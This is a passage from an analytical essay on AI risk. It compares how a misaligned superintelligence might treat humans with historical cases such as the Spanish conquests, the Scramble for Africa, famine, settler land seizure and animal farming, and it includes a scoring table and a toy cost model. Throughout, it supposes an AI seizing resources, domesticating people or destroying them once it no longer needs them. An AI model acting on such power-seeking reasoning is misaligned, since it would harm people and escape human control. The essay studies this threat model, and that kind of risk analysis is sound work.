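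An AI with alien goals would share the Spaniards' interest in resources, but not their wish for rank, glory or converts. It would need allies only if its advantage were as small as the Spaniards'. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* acknowledges that the comparison assumes that several AIs are competing, that some expect to fall behind, and that none suddenly leaps far ahead. After such a leap, an AI would not need to make promises to allies or terrorize enemies, as Cortés did.

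Spain eventually broke treaties with many of its Indigenous allies, but the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. Thompson's model, in which competition between AIs limits what each can take, assumes that people can move to a less greedy ruler. In Mexico, rivalry among the conquerors did little to help anyone else, and mostly gave each Spaniard a reason to grab land and workers before another did.

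### The Scramble for Africa

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, compares thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong to past disasters, including the Scramble for Africa. Between about 1880 and 1914, European states negotiated with one another to divide up nearly the whole continent. They drew borders with little regard for the people who lived there, and took labour and raw materials for their own economies. The essay describes these states as powerful optimizers that gave almost no weight to local values, and argues that a misaligned superintelligence would treat all life on Earth the same way.

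The colonial powers paid attention to local institutions when it saved them money. British governors often left chiefs in office because replacing them with British officials would have been expensive. This hardly weakens the comparison with an indifferent AI, since an indifferent agent would also keep whatever was useful. The word "optimizer" fits the colonial powers less well. Many colonies cost more than they brought in, and governments took them for prestige or to keep a rival out. An AI with alien goals would have no use for prestige, but it might well seize resources early to stop another AI from getting them.

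The Scramble for Africa is probably most informative about how rivalry among the powerful affects the weak. The European powers were rivals, yet they agreed on rules for partition at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which included no African rulers, and they never fought a major war over Africa. Their rivalry did help Ethiopia, which bought rifles from several European suppliers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. By 1914 it was one of only two independent states left in Africa. People might get similar help from one AI against another, but only if that AI wanted something they could offer.

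The essay's cases were also selected for their bad outcomes. That is reasonable for the essay's aim, which is to show that each kind of failure has happened before. But the cases can't show how often a strong newcomer leaves the weak alone, because a search for disasters excludes those outcomes.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, that unequal agents with different goals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or disregard. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers find it easier to avoid jellyfish than to exterminate them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, a bee in 10,000 BC that worried about humans would have been right that they were dangerous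 but would have overestimated the risk.

He expects AI to follow the same pattern. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so ability alone gives no reason to expect destruction. For example, an AI that wanted a rare orchid could build robots to search for it or hire people, who can already walk and see. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that the main reason humans never formed joint enterprises with ants is that the two can't communicate, whereas an AI could talk to us.

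Brennan-Marquez's argument depends heavily on which species he counts. He notes that there are vastly more ocean species that humans avoid or ignore than mammals they have ever met, but most of those ocean species live where people have had little reason to build or farm. A better comparison is with creatures whose habitat people want, and there the record is much worse. Wild mammals now account for only about 4 per cent of total mammal mass, and humans and their livestock make up the rest. Brennan-Marquez concedes that human activity has ruined many rainforest species that people had nothing against, and that an AI bent on turning the Earth into a perfect sphere would doom civilization.

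His claim about ability also leaves out what the AI would gain from the resources people use. Suppose avoiding people takes an AI 60 units of effort. Destroying them takes 100 but frees land and energy worth 30, for a net loss of 70, so the AI avoids them. If the AI becomes ten times as capable and both options take a tenth of the effort, avoiding people loses it 6 units, while destroying them gains it 20, because the land and energy are worth as much as before. Greater ability has made both options easier, as he says, but it has also made destroying people the better option for the AI.

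Cooperation can be bad for the weaker side too. He suggests that an AI might domesticate people, and that domestication has not been a catastrophe for Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt for food. Chickens have fared worse, because although farming has made them far more numerous, most live short lives in crowded sheds.

Brennan-Marquez is still right that an indifferent agent has no reason to attack anyone who has nothing it wants and cannot get in its way. Whether people would be in that position depends on how much of the Earth an AI wanted. An AI that spent its time playing Go in a few data centres might leave people alone, but one that used every resource it could reach would not.

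### Scoring the cases

The table compares the main historical cases with two kinds of AI. One has alien goals and gives human welfare no weight. The other has a humanlike persona and has learned something like contempt, anger and sympathy from human writing. Both have machines to do their work and rivals of similar strength, and neither fears human punishment.

A precedent scores one point for each feature that matches. The motive matches an alien AI if an agent with no feelings about the victims would have had reason to do much the same thing, and a humanlike AI if contempt, anger or a wish to dominate made the harm noticeably worse. Need matches both kinds of AI if the strong side could manage without the victims. Restraints match an alien AI if sympathy and outside pressure did little for the victims, and a humanlike AI if people on the strong side did something to limit the harm. Division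 matches if the strong were rivals, and the power gap matches if the victims could not fight back effectively.

| Case | AI with alien goals | AI with a humanlike persona |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners in 1941 | 3: need, restraints, power gap | 3: motive, need, power gap |
| Police Battalion 101 | 3: need, restraints, power gap | 3: motive, need, power gap |
| American troops and Japanese soldiers | 2: need, restraints | 2: motive, need |
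| Herero and Nama | 1: power gap | 3: motive, restraints, power gap |
| Atlantic slavery | 3: motive, division, power gap | 4: motive, restraints, division, power gap |
| Spanish conquests | 2: motive, division | 3: motive, restraints, division |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 2: motive, power gap | 3: motive, restraints, power gap |
| Terror in colonial wars | 2: motive, restraints | 1: motive |
| Congo Free State | 3: motive, division, power gap | 3: motive, division, power gap |
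| Scramble for Africa | 4: motive, restraints, division, power gap | 3: motive, division, power gap |
| Bengal famine | 4: motive, need, restraints, power gap | 3: motive (doubtful), need, power gap |
| Settlers taking land in Queensland | 4: motive, need, restraints, power gap | 3: motive, need, power gap |
| Animal farming | 4: motive, restraints, division, power gap | 2: division, power gap |

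These scores are judgements, and a difference of one point means little. The specific criteria that match matter more, and motive matters most. The Soviet prisoners score 3 in both columns, but an alien AI would have had no reason to starve them while keeping Western prisoners alive, unless it feared retaliation only for harming the Western prisoners. The case shows how badly helpless and unneeded people can fare, but not why such an AI would start mistreating them. A humanlike AI could have the same reason the Germans had, if it learned to regard some people as vermin.

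Contempt-driven cases are mostly relevant to AIs with humanlike personas. Trotha pursued the Herero even though this deprived his own colony of labour it wanted. An agent that cared only about resources would have stopped sooner. If models trained on human writing can acquire that kind of contempt, the Herero case is a warning about them. Colonial terror scores low in both columns because it is a precedent for an AI that still needs people to obey it, and the AIs in the table do not.

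Cases of neglect, land seizure and farming are better guides to how an AI with alien goals might treat humans. The British government could manage without the labourers who starved in Bengal, and a government that was merely indifferent to them might also have sent the grain elsewhere. The Queensland farmers would have gained just as much from the land if they had not been racist, so theirs is the closest case to the land example.

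Animal farming resembles the case of an alien AI in every respect except that farmers need their animals. That difference could be decisive, because a secure AI would have little reason to keep people for what they produce. Wild animals whose habitat became farmland may be the closer parallel. Farming is also a weak guide to how a humanlike AI would treat people, because a model that learned its attitudes from human writing learned them from people who mostly care far more about other people than about farm animals.

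Some of the more hopeful endings may not carry over to either kind of AI. Slaves and Congolese villagers got some protection from being useful, which humans could lose if machines did their work. Reformers like those who ended Leopold's rule would have no leverage over an AI that no longer feared anyone. Britain's abolition of slavery is a slightly better precedent for a humanlike AI, since some of the pressure for it came from sympathy on the stronger side. An AI with similar sympathy might change its conduct, but no one could force it to.

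### The missing case of pure indifference

A sceptic could reject the whole table because every perpetrator in it was a human who felt sympathy for somebody, cared what somebody thought of him, and needed other people to feed him, obey him or bear his children. History has no example of a powerful person who gave no weight to anyone else's welfare. Even a psychopath, who may feel almost no sympathy, lives among people who can put him in prison, and usually wants money, status or excitement from them.

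If sympathy and fear of disapproval reduced the harm in these cases, an agent without either would have done at least as much damage for the same gain, and the historical record understates the danger from such an agent. The stronger side did find it easier to do harm when it saw less of the result, as with the shareholders in slaving voyages and the men of Police Battalion 101.

History probably overstates how much cruelty to expect from an indifferent AI, because much of the humiliation in the historical record came from anger, pride and racial contempt.

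No human ruler has ever been able to do without other people, so historians can't say what a person would do if they could replace everyone, as an AI might one day be able to. The closest precedents are cases where the powerful did not need a particular group, and those groups often fared very badly.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes the example of cyanobacteria, which began filling the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago and, according to the essay, poisoned most of the life then on Earth. The cyanobacteria had no feelings about the organisms they killed, but they also had no plans, so unlike an AI, they could not have chosen a less destructive way to grow. Their example shows that a process can ruin its surroundings without malice, which few people doubt. It doesn't show that this is the usual result, since most microbes have never caused a mass extinction.

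We can learn almost nothing from the historical record about the question that divides Christiano and Yudkowsky, whether an AI would care about people a tiny amount or not at all. The difference would affect what an AI did only when sparing people required almost no sacrifice, and in most of the cases in the table the strong side would have had to give up a good deal to spare its victims. India gives up very little by keeping outsiders away from North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have bows and spears. But workers on shrimp farms cut or crush the eyestalks of live females to make them produce more eggs, although stunning them first would add little to the expense. The farmers may doubt that shrimp feel pain, or they may not care. Humans sometimes show mercy when it requires little sacrifice and sometimes don't, but they already have some sympathy for others, so we can't infer from these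 examples whether an AI would have any.
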